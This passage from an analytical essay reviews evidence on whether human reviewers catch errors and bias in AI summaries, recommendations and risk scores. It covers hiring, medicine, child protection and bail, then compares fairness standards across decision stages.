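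Doctors also report omissions more often than inventions. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from 10 physicians on 147 summaries of patients' notes. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in the notes it covered. The count includes only the omissions physicians noticed, so the true number may well be higher. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could handle only short inputs, so current systems may omit less.

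Without a model's summary, people often have to read the record in a hurry. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found that, for simulated general practice records, GPT-4's summaries were less likely than clinicians' to omit important information. Clinicians took a median of just over seven minutes to read a record, and a standard UK appointment lasts ten minutes. A summary can therefore add to what a busy doctor knows, even if it is less complete for some patients than for others.

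If reviewers do read the original, it matters whether they read it before or after the summary. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 participants, who considered buying four products for a friend and read both an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews. Each summary had a favourable and an unfavourable version. A summary moved participants' attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, but by about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. Participants considered the reviews more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

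The reviews had about the same influence in either order, and could displace an impression the summary had created. This is encouraging for reviewers who go on to read the original. But four short reviews take only a minute or two to read, and a caseworker with a one-page summary of a ninety-page file may never open the file. The results may also not carry over from camera reviews to decisions about people.

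One randomised trial gives good evidence that doctors don't copy a model's output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test ordering and treatment plans did not differ significantly. A comparison of whole groups could still miss an omission that changed the decision for a few patients.

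Many tools now link each statement in a summary to its source. In a pilot study, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians with linked summaries often reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate. Readers of court judgments in *JudgmentLens* (2026) used similar links to check the tool's interpretations, although a link sometimes opened several passages that they had to reread. Links help reviewers find false statements but are much less useful for finding omissions, because a missing fact has no link.

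### Highlighting and attention

Highlighting avoids this problem in principle, since the whole text stays in view. It can also help readers notice what they skipped. In *TractorBeam* (2026), a study of a tool that marks passages in research papers, one reader returned to a table they had missed by skipping the background section.

Readers may treat unmarked text as unimportant, and if they read only the highlighted text, it serves as a summary. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with legal experts who tried a tool that shows less important words in paler grey. Several found this close to how they mark up documents themselves, and one said it was "basically sparing me from doing the first reading". The experts mainly worried that they would miss a small word or cross-reference that changes the meaning of a clause.

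Highlights can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to check models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each. Some students saw answers with coloured highlights that matched each step to a fact in the question. They worked about 25 per cent faster than students without highlights and recognised 84 per cent of correct answers, compared with 79 per cent. But they recognised only 55 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent for students without highlights.

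Whether that is an improvement depends on what the review is for. Suppose the same rates held for 1,000 answers, of which 950 were correct. With highlights, reviewers would make about 170 mistakes instead of 215, because they would reject fewer correct answers. But they would also let through about 23 wrong answers instead of 14. An organisation that counts only total accuracy would see an improvement, even though its reviewers would catch fewer of the model's errors.

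Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found no such effect from highlighting. Their 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with the help of GPT-4's verdict. Highlighting the relevant phrases did not significantly change how often people followed a wrong verdict, whereas adding written reasons led them to follow wrong verdicts more often. The results may differ because the highlights in HoT traced an argument for the answer, much as written reasons do. The tutoring study could also easily have missed a moderate effect, because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts per format. Its highlights nearly doubled the time people took without significantly improving their accuracy.

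### Hard cases

Some flags have only one usual response. This was almost true of the flag in the hotline experiment, since the instructions gave "risk of violence" as the only reason to call the police, yet people still felt free to ignore it. A workplace rule that staff must call the police whenever the flag appears would remove that freedom, however the flag was worded. Reviewers also have less freedom when their task is to classify something. GPT-4's verdict on the tutors' praise was a description, but it also answered the question the participants had been given. When the verdict was wrong, non-tutors answered wrongly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent without help.

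A numerical score lets the reviewer decide what level of risk calls for action. In the mole example, a doctor who saw "8 per cent" could apply their own threshold of 20 per cent. Showing a model's confidence may also help people decide when to trust it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that participants relied on the model more once they could see its confidence, and interprets this as better-judged reliance. But the reviewer must know what the number measures. A risk of "reoffending", for example, could refer to arrests or to convictions. Organisations can also attach actions to scores, which in effect turns the scores into recommendations. Adam and colleagues note that some US courts do this when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

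A ranked list doesn't name an action either, but the number of places available can imply one. If the firm's recruiter has 10 posts to fill and a ranked list of 100 candidates, the top 10 are in effect the model's recommendation. Ranks also hide how close the candidates are. The tenth and eleventh may be almost identical, yet choosing the eleventh over the tenth feels as if it needs a reason. No experiments seem to compare ranked lists directly with flags or recommendations for decisions about people. The firm could show the shortlist in random order, which would leave the recruiter freer to judge but would lose any useful information in the ranking.

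Suppose the recruiter reads a one-paragraph summary of each CV, and rejects an applicant whose summary omits a licence that the job requires. The model recommended nothing, so the firm's records would show an independent human decision. A summary with a fixed entry for each requirement would have been safer, because the model would have had to write "licence: none found", and the recruiter could have checked that against the CV. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* takes this approach with heart-failure patients, building each summary from a fixed list of items relevant to the disease. This approach works only for facts that someone thought to list, so an applicant with an unusual but relevant qualification would still depend on the recruiter opening the CV.

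## Whether reviewers correct a biased model

A recruiter who opens the CV might find the missing licence. Premise 3 (the person corrects the faults) holds only if recruiters do catch such errors, and override the model mainly when it is wrong. A recruiter who overrides good and bad advice at the same rate will often reject the model's advice without making a better decision.

Reviewers can rely on a model too much or too little. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following a model's output when it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a model, often after seeing it make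 a mistake, even when it would have helped. Researchers have mostly found over-reliance in diagnosis, where there is a right answer to find, and aversion in forecasts of how people will behave, where any forecaster is sometimes wrong. Hiring involves both kinds of task, since a recruiter checks facts about a candidate's past and predicts future performance.

Selective adherence means following a model's output mainly when it agrees with what the reviewer already favoured. It is harder to notice because a reviewer who does this accepts some outputs and rejects others, as a careful reviewer would.

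### Biased advice about equally good candidates

Wilson and colleagues tested over-reliance with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 CV-screening tasks online. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth had experience for a different job and was included as an attention check. Anyone who rejected the fifth candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

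The advice was simulated. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates as often as the three real language models had in the researchers' tests, or favoured the other group at the same rate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the advice and the participants favoured White candidates, in per cent.

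| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 |
| Moderate, against White candidates | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
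| Severe, against White candidates | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 13.8 |

Without advice, participants showed no significant preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the model's. When the bias was severe, they resisted it slightly but still favoured the recommended group about 90 per cent of the time for high-status jobs.

These people had little reason to reject the advice. ChatGPT had written the work histories, 40 other people had rated them, and the researchers had kept the four most similar in quality for each job. Following the advice did not mean choosing a weaker candidate, and any single choice was defensible. As with the benefits model, the bias showed only across many cases. Advice probably has the most influence when it breaks a tie, so people might follow it less when a recommended candidate is plainly worse. But a real shortlist contains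 many near-ties, where a small bias in the model determines who gets an interview.

The participants were also not professional recruiters, and they earned a fixed fee however well they chose. In 15 per cent of the original 2,300 tasks, they picked the unqualified fifth candidate, whom the model never recommended. The researchers discarded those tasks. Such choices suggest some haste, although the time limit roughly matches the pace of real screening. Participants with hiring experience resisted the bias no better than the others, but few had much experience.

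Participants who called the advice unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. When severe bias followed the familiar stereotype, with White candidates in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones, their choices changed by 4 per cent on average. When the bias ran the other way, their choices changed by 49.3 per cent. They may have recognised the first kind of bias and missed the second. This comparison was exploratory, but it bears on current models, whose biases may be unfamiliar, because a recruiter who watches for the old bias could miss a new one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on paired CVs for real US job postings. The only model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, and the direction of the bias reversed across later generations.

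Some participants took an implicit-association test before screening the CVs. The test uses differences in how fast people sort words and pictures to indicate which ideas they associate, here race and social status. Taking it first shifted choices away from the stereotype by about 13 per cent, but this was only a trend, as none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so if the effect is real, it may come more from being reminded about stereotypes than from having their associations measured.

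### Advice that professionals mostly ignored

A large experiment for the European Commission found much weaker reliance. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Unlike Wilson's participants, the professionals had money at stake, because they earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

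About a third of the participants decided alone. The others received grades from a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, rather than from a language model. One version, called "generic", used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" version left both out. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

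Participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the overall grades were two steps apart. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, despite the warning.

Yet the discriminatory model changed whom participants chose. Participants without advice slightly favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model participants discriminated against women. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, but this result is less striking because participants without advice already leaned towards Germans, and the fair model did not remove that preference.

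Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. This does not show that participants used the advice selectively, because someone who prefers men will agree more often with a model that prefers men, even without looking at its advice. The regressions are a better test, and in them participants' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount with either model as with no model. The experiment therefore shows only that people kept their own biases when they had advice.

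Several things may explain why these professionals followed advice so much less than Wilson's participants. Their applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so the professionals had grounds for making their own choice. They had also stated their preferences beforehand and seen them in a table, which may have strengthened those preferences. And people tend to distrust algorithms for forecasts like how many sums a stranger will solve.

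### Why weak following still passes bias on

A simple model shows how near-complete following and weak following can both transmit bias. Let *h* be the share of places a reviewer would give to group A without advice, *m* the share the model recommends, and *f* the weight the reviewer puts on the model, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (copies it). The resulting share is

*r* = (1 − *f*)·*h* + *f*·*m*, or equivalently *r* − *h* = *f*·(*m* − *h*)

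The reviewer's choices move a fraction *f* of the way towards the model's. For high-status jobs, the figures from Wilson and colleagues imply that *f* was about 0.8 under severe bias and about 1 under moderate bias. These estimates are rough because the experiment did not measure *f* directly.

Suppose the firm's model also recommends 10 people on the shortlist to hire, 8 from group A and 2 from group B, and that the recruiter alone would have chosen 5 from each. With *f* at 0.9, group A gets on average 7.7 of the 10 jobs. With *f* at 0.2, it gets 5.6. Nobody would notice that in one round of hiring, but over 1,000 jobs it comes to 560 for group A and 440 for group B. Lowering *f* reduces the harm but doesn't remove it unless *f* is zero.

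A recruiter who gives the model's advice zero weight is deciding without it. Premise 3 holds only if reviewers give the advice less weight when it is biased or wrong, and neither experiment found much of a reduction. Wilson's participants gave severely biased advice somewhat less weight than moderately biased advice, and Gaudeul's gave the fair and discriminatory models the same weight.

A high override rate also does not show that a reviewer is catching errors. A reviewer who rejects 45 per cent of the model's choices at random has a catch rate of 45 per cent. If 10 of 100 choices are wrong, that reviewer will correct 4 or 5 of them but also overturn about 40 good ones.

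Selective adherence can lead to unfair results even when the model is fair. Suppose the model recommends 5 people from each group, and a recruiter who prefers group A accepts all its recommendations from that group but replaces one in five from group B with someone from A. Group A then gets 6 of the 10 jobs. If the model instead recommends 8 people from group A and 2 from group B, the same recruiter hires an average of 8.4 and 1.6, which is more unequal than the model's recommendations.

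### Good advice and doctors who accept it

Ignoring models in general would have serious drawbacks as a defence against bias, as Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman speaking the same lines. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After answering each of the first two, they read a prepared reply from GPT-4. For the other two, they could ask the model anything. They could then change their answers.

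The physicians' average scores rose from 47 to 65 per cent for the White man and from 63 to 80 per cent for the Black woman, a gain of about 18 percentage points in each case. At first, only 12 per cent of the physicians answered the question about urgency correctly. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most chose a stress test within two or three days, and about a quarter would have waited a week.

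GPT-4's advice showed no bias, since its suggestions stayed the same when the researchers queried it repeatedly with and without the patient's race and gender. The trial therefore supports the claim that physicians will accept good advice without treating the two patients more unequally, but it cannot show whether they would have corrected biased advice. With 25 physicians in each group and a single case, it could also have missed a moderate difference in how much the two patients benefited. Equally good advice barely narrowed the existing gap between the patients, which went from 16 points to 15.

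The same willingness to change could do harm if the advice got worse. When the researchers repeated their prompts on a version of ChatGPT from May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. Most of the physicians had made this mistake on their own, so the model's advice would have confirmed it.

Doctors can evidently defer to a model on one task and underuse it on another. Goh and colleagues cite an earlier trial, also with 50 physicians, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnosis, although the model alone did better than the physicians.

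### When the result depends on the model

An earlier experiment suggests that a model's bias does not always predict the bias of the workflow that uses it. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed online workers eight professional biographies with names and job titles removed. Four belonged to people in a target occupation, such as surgeons, and four to people in a similar one, such as physicians, with two men and two women in each group. The workers had to pick the four people in the target occupation.

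Some workers had no advice, while others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model that judges a text by which words it contains, or a random draw. Both models are older than today's language models. The screen looked the same whichever source supplied the advice. The table shows the share of women correctly picked minus the share of men correctly picked, in percentage points. A positive number favours women, and an asterisk marks a significant gap.

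| Occupation | Workers alone | Neural network alone | Workers with neural network | Word model alone | Workers with word model | Workers with random advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9* | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* | +7 |
| Teacher | +10* | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 | +3 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* | −13* |

The neural network reduced the workers' bias in the paralegal task even though it had a similar bias. In the surgeon task, the word model appeared to create a bias against women, where workers alone had shown no significant gap. The model's bias may not explain this result, because random advice, which had no real bias, produced nearly as large a gap.

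Workers were more likely to accept the word model's mistakes than the neural network's. In the surgeon task they accepted 81 per cent of them, compared with 65 per cent of the neural network's mistakes and 56 per cent of the mistakes in random advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the word model's choices more because they were easier to understand. Workers also picked the right surgeons more often with the word model (74 per cent) than with the neural network (68 per cent) or alone (61 per cent), so an employer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the more biased workflow.

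### Child-protection workers and risk scores

Online tasks leave out much of what a professional knows about a real case. The best evidence from workplaces is older and mostly concerns risk scores, which a statistical model calculates from records. Some of it is more favourable to human review.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced such a score in August 2016 for staff who answer its child-welfare hotline. The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported to the hotline again. The worker decides whether to send an investigator. When the score for removal was among the highest, the system marked an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. The county later discovered that a fault had put some wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so some workers had seen wrong scores.

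De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the scores that workers saw up to December 2017 with those they should have seen. Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of the cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators' findings support those decisions. Among the families they visited in that range, they opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and 15 per cent of the others.

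Workers were worse at catching false alarms. They overrode the system in 34 per cent of all cases that it showed as mandatory to investigate, and in 43 per cent of those that a correct score would not have made mandatory. This is better than overriding at random, but not by much.

This kind of error was also easier to catch. The calculation used wrong values, but the workers could look up the correct ones in the county's records, and they had heard the call themselves. By contrast, a model that has learned a racial bias from past decisions may use accurate records, so a worker who checks them will find nothing wrong.

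Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that workers in the same county had reduced the racial gap the score alone would have produced. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with better data that the county supplied later. Acting on the score alone would have meant investigating 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers who used the score investigated 50.2 per cent of Black children and 43.1 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

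Part of the difference might be because following the score alone would have meant sending out far more investigators. But even the "mandatory" category, which covered only about a quarter of the children, included 32.5 per cent of the Black children and 20.8 per cent of the white children. A stricter cut-off would therefore probably not have eliminated the gap.

Before the score existed, workers had investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. The disparity among workers using the score was therefore much smaller than under full automation, but about the same as under the county's earlier practice. These rates also don't show which children needed an investigation. The score alone was more accurate than the workers in the first analysis but slightly less accurate in the corrected one, so Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion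 about accuracy.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence of benefit. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 cases in another US child-protection agency, where teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could consult a score that predicted the risk of foster care. The score came with no recommended action, and the team could disregard it.

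Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Teams with the score also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm. Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample, so that result is less certain. Gaps in harm between disadvantaged and other children fell by about half, but the reductions were not statistically significant.

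The teams did not just investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score left them free to discuss things it did not cover, such as who lived in the household and whether the family's circumstances had recently changed. The gains came mostly in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have, though they could not test this directly because the law and practical obstacles ruled out leaving decisions to the algorithm.

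### Judges who override leniency

Judges in Kentucky are a less favourable example. For decades the state had scored arrested people on the risk that they would miss a court date or commit another offence before trial. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for anyone whose risk was low or moderate. According to a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by four, from 63 to 67 per cent.

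*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk, before and after the law. It estimated that the recommendation itself still increased decisions not to set money bail by 30 to 40 per cent in these borderline cases. The risk calculation had not changed, so judges were not responding to a better prediction. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame if the defendant reoffends. That would give reviewers a reason to follow a model whether or not they believe its prediction.

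Black defendants gained less from the change. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), an earlier version of the same research, found that the recommendation widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Most of the widening occurred because judges who heard more cases with Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

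Such a gap can arise even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose two courts each hear 100 cases in which the model recommends leniency, and one follows 80 per cent of the recommendations while the other follows 40 per cent. If 20 defendants in the first court and 60 in the second are Black, then 50 per cent of all Black defendants benefit, compared with about 67 per cent of white defendants. Checking each judge separately would reveal no racial difference. The same could happen in a firm whose recruiters work in different cities.

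Megan Stevenson, who also studied the Kentucky reform, described a more direct kind of bias to The Intercept (2020). By her account, judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. A label that doesn't specify an action lets reviewers use their own judgment, as in the hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, but they may then interpret the same label differently for different people.

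Virginia's courts used risk scores in sentencing, with similar results. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reported that judges were more likely to follow recommendations of leniency for white defendants. The tool was meant to reduce the prison population but produced no net reduction. The abstract of the published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) omits the racial finding, so the 2019 result is best treated as provisional. According to the same abstract, strictly following the tool would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences. Some of the judges' overrides may therefore have reflected a defensible view that young defendants deserve mercy, and others racial bias.

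### What makes an override helpful

These cases differ most obviously in what the reviewer knew that the model did not. The hotline workers had the call itself and the correct records, and the child-protection teams knew about changes in the family. In Gaudeul's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the model and the professionals the same information about each applicant, so an override could reflect a preference or a different guess, but not a fact the model had missed. Wilson's participants had full CVs, but no information that distinguished the good candidates by merit.

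However, extra information does not guarantee better decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites Hoffman and colleagues' 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms that used a job test. Managers could overrule the test's results, and those who appeared to make more exceptions made worse hires on average. This correlation does not prove that the exceptions caused the worse hires. But managers can have information about an applicant that a test lacks and still give the wrong facts too much weight.

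Time helps people use what they know. De-Arteaga and colleagues list time to inspect the records among the likely reasons for the hotline workers' success, and they cite research linking time pressure and complicated tasks to over-reliance. Yet Grimon and Mills's teams, much like bail judges, had only minutes for each case. One member looked up the family's records while another took notes, and the team discussed the case before deciding. A recruiter working alone for the same few minutes can't divide the work or discuss the decision in this way. The score appears to have improved equity more in larger teams.

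Feedback may be the hardest thing to provide, and without it reviewers may become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate. A judge will probably hear about it if a released defendant reoffends, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders have the same problem, and that it may push people towards harsh decisions. The firm's recruiter will likewise learn about a bad hire but never about a good applicant who went elsewhere. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed professionals who complained that they could not tell whether their own decisions or the AI's had turned out well, and who asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

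Reviewers' own preferences can make decisions fairer or less fair. Grimon and Mills credit social workers' concern for fairness with protecting Hispanic and low-income families from the excess investigations that the score alone would have caused. In Gaudeul's experiment, professionals moved away from the fair model towards the applicants they personally favoured. Those interviewed afterwards said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. If such people are told only that they may override the model, they still do not know which reasons are acceptable. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from Gaudeul's experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

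Experience of working without the model may matter too. The hotline workers had learned to judge calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started after it was introduced would do as well. The firm's recruiter might likewise never have ranked a hundred CVs without help.

Field evidence on language models themselves is more limited. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a randomised study by Jabarian and Henkel (2026) in which an AI voice system interviewed applicants and human recruiters evaluated and hired them. The study tracked offers, job starts, retention and productivity in a real hiring workflow. Because the AI system did not evaluate applicants, the study cannot show whether recruiters would correct a biased recommendation.

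The child-protection results also may not carry over to language models. The older scores used only coded records, so anyone who had heard the call had information that the score left out. A language model can read the notes of the call, the file and the CV, often more thoroughly than the reviewer has time to. As models use more of the written case, the reviewer's advantage is increasingly limited to what nobody has written down, such as how an applicant answers an unexpected question. The firm's recruiter could learn this by interviewing applicants before making the final choice, but would interview only those on the shortlist.

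## Which fairness standards apply at each stage

Suppose the recruiter uses those interviews well and chooses among the shortlisted applicants without bias. Under premise 4 (only the final outcome needs to be fair and consistent), how the model treated the two groups would matter only if it made the final selection unfair. Whether it did depends on which standard of fairness is used, and three widely used standards can give different results for the same shortlist.

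### Three standards of fairness

The simplest standard is equal selection rates. If s_A is the share of group A's applicants who pass a stage and s_B is the share of group B's, the standard requires s_A = s_B. US regulators have long used a looser version, the four-fifths rule, which compares each group with the group that passes most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

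A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of "adverse impact", as long as the gap is too large to be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues check for chance with

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants and p is the selection rate for the two groups together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. Adverse impact can start an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved the withdrawal of its guidelines on adverse impact in December 2026, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), but the ratio remains a convenient measure.

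Equal true-positive rates, also called equal opportunity, is a standard that counts only qualified people:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

For example, suppose a job requires a licence. Of the 500 applicants in each group, 150 in group A and 100 in group B have one. A model that shortlists 60 licence-holders from A and 40 from B has selected 40 per cent of the qualified people in each group, so it meets this standard. But it has selected 12 per cent of all applicants in A and 8 per cent in B, so it fails the four-fifths rule. Finding out who is qualified can be difficult. An employer can check a licence, but a label such as "would perform well" often comes from managers' past ratings, which may contain the bias that the test should detect.

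Counterfactual fairness requires that the same person would get the same result with another name or group:

f(x, a) = f(x, b)

Here x is the rest of the application, and a and b are the two names or groups. Stricter versions also change whatever group membership has caused, such as a career break, so they require a theory of what caused what. A model can pass the simple name test and still select the groups at different rates. For example, a model that marks down every career break treats a given CV the same under any name, but it will shortlist fewer women wherever women take more breaks.

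*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses conditional parity, a general formula that covers many fairness standards. It requires that people who are alike in some respect z have the same chance of selection whatever their group. The standards differ in what z contains, and choosing z means deciding which differences between people may legitimately affect the result.

| Standard | Model's output | Shortlist | Final decision |
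|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Equal shares of each group score above the cut-off | Equal shares of each group's applicants get on the list | Equal shares of each group's applicants get the job |
| Equal true-positive rates | Qualified people score above the cut-off equally often in each group | Qualified people are equally likely to get on the list | Qualified people are equally likely to get the job |
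| Counterfactual fairness | The same CV gets the same score or summary under another name | A change of name moves nobody on or off the list | The recruiter would make the same choice under another name |

The standards are easier to test at some stages than at others. A firm can rerun a model on the same CV with a different name, as auditors of medical triage models do. But a recruiter will remember the CV, so the firm has to compare recruiters who saw different versions. True-positive rates are hard to measure at any stage, because the firm sees how well people work only if it hires them. To measure them, someone would have to independently assess a sample of the rejected applicants.

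### A shortlist of 60 and 40

In the running example all 1,000 applicants are equally qualified, so each group's selection rate equals its true-positive rate. Suppose the model's shortlist contains 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. The rates are then 12 per cent for group A and 8 per cent for group B, the impact ratio is 0.67 and z is 2.1. The shortlist therefore fails both standards, and chance would not easily explain the gap.

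A group's chance of being hired is its chance of being shortlisted multiplied by its chance of being chosen from the shortlist, so the impact ratios of the two stages also multiply. If the model shortlists 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, out of equal numbers of applicants, its impact ratio is 0.67. A recruiter who treats the shortlisted people alike and hires 10 per cent of each group will hire 6 from A and 4 from B. The recruiter's stage is fair, with a ratio of 1, but the ratio for the whole workflow is 0.67 × 1 = 0.67, so the model's gap remains in full.

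The same multiplication reveals a gap in refusals under the DWP's fraud model. Employees refused referred requests from non-UK and UK nationals at about the same rate, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so refusals by this route were about 2.2 times as common among them. Similar refusal rates at the second stage do not remove this gap, though different rates of fraud could explain it.

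The fault is also hard to detect in the final outcome. With 6 hires against 4, z is only 0.6, although the ratio is the same as on the shortlist. An unbiased workflow would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about three times in four. The firm would need roughly ten such rounds of hiring before the gap became significant, so even someone who cares only about final outcomes has a reason to test the shortlist.

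The recruiter could balance the numbers by hiring 5 people from each group. That means hiring 12.5 per cent of B's shortlisted members and 8.3 per cent of A's, so B's rate is 1.5 times A's. The ratio for the workflow rises to 1, but this doesn't help the people the model's bias harmed. An unbiased model would have shortlisted about 50 from each group, so about ten members of B are missing from the list. Each of them lost a one-in-ten chance of being hired, which adds up to about one job. The recruiter gives that job to the 40 members of B who were already on the list, by raising their chances from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

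Balancing also violates counterfactual fairness at the recruiter's stage, since anyone on the shortlist would now do better as a member of B than as a member of A. For members of A whom an unbiased model would have shortlisted, the chances fall from 10 to 8.3 per cent, and some of them may have a legal complaint.

The 5–5 result still has something in its favour. Before the model screens the CVs, a random applicant from either group has a 1 per cent chance of a job (12 per cent of 8.3 per cent, or 8 per cent of 12.5 per cent). Someone who did not know how the model would assess their CV would have no reason to prefer being in either group. But the screening rules out some members of B who would have stayed in the running had they been members of A. Whether the 5–5 result is fair depends on whether an employer owes fairness to groups or to each applicant.

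### Judging only the final decision

One argument for assessing fairness only at the final decision is that a fairer prediction need not produce a fairer decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows how this can happen when the decision-maker holds mistaken beliefs about the groups.

In the model, a decision-maker estimates some quantity, such as how well an applicant will perform, and expects a gap of δ between two groups. The actual gap in the data, Δ, is smaller. The machine bases its prediction on the past results of n similar people, half from each group. A group-blind prediction averages all n results, while a group-aware prediction averages each group's results separately.

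Pooling is a natural fairness constraint. If an organisation acted on the pooled average automatically, two people who differed only in their group would get the same estimate. A person who reads the pooled average, however, learns about the general level and nothing about the difference between the groups. In a simple version of the model they correct the level and keep their gap of δ. If they see separate averages, their expected gap becomes

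(σ²·δ + (n/2)·τ²·Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)·τ²)

where σ² is how much individuals vary and τ² is how unsure the decision-maker was to begin with. This is a weighted average of the believed gap and the real one, and it moves towards the real one as the data accumulate.

Suppose the decision-maker believes the gap between two groups is 10 points, the real gap is 2, and the data get three times the weight of the belief. If the predictions are used automatically, the blind one gives a gap of 0 and the aware one a gap of 2. If they are used as advice, the blind one leaves the gap at 10 and the aware one reduces it to (10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4. Blinding the prediction is therefore fairer when the decision is automated but less fair when a person makes it. With enough data, the aware prediction also makes the person's estimates more accurate, so narrowing the gap no longer means giving up accuracy.

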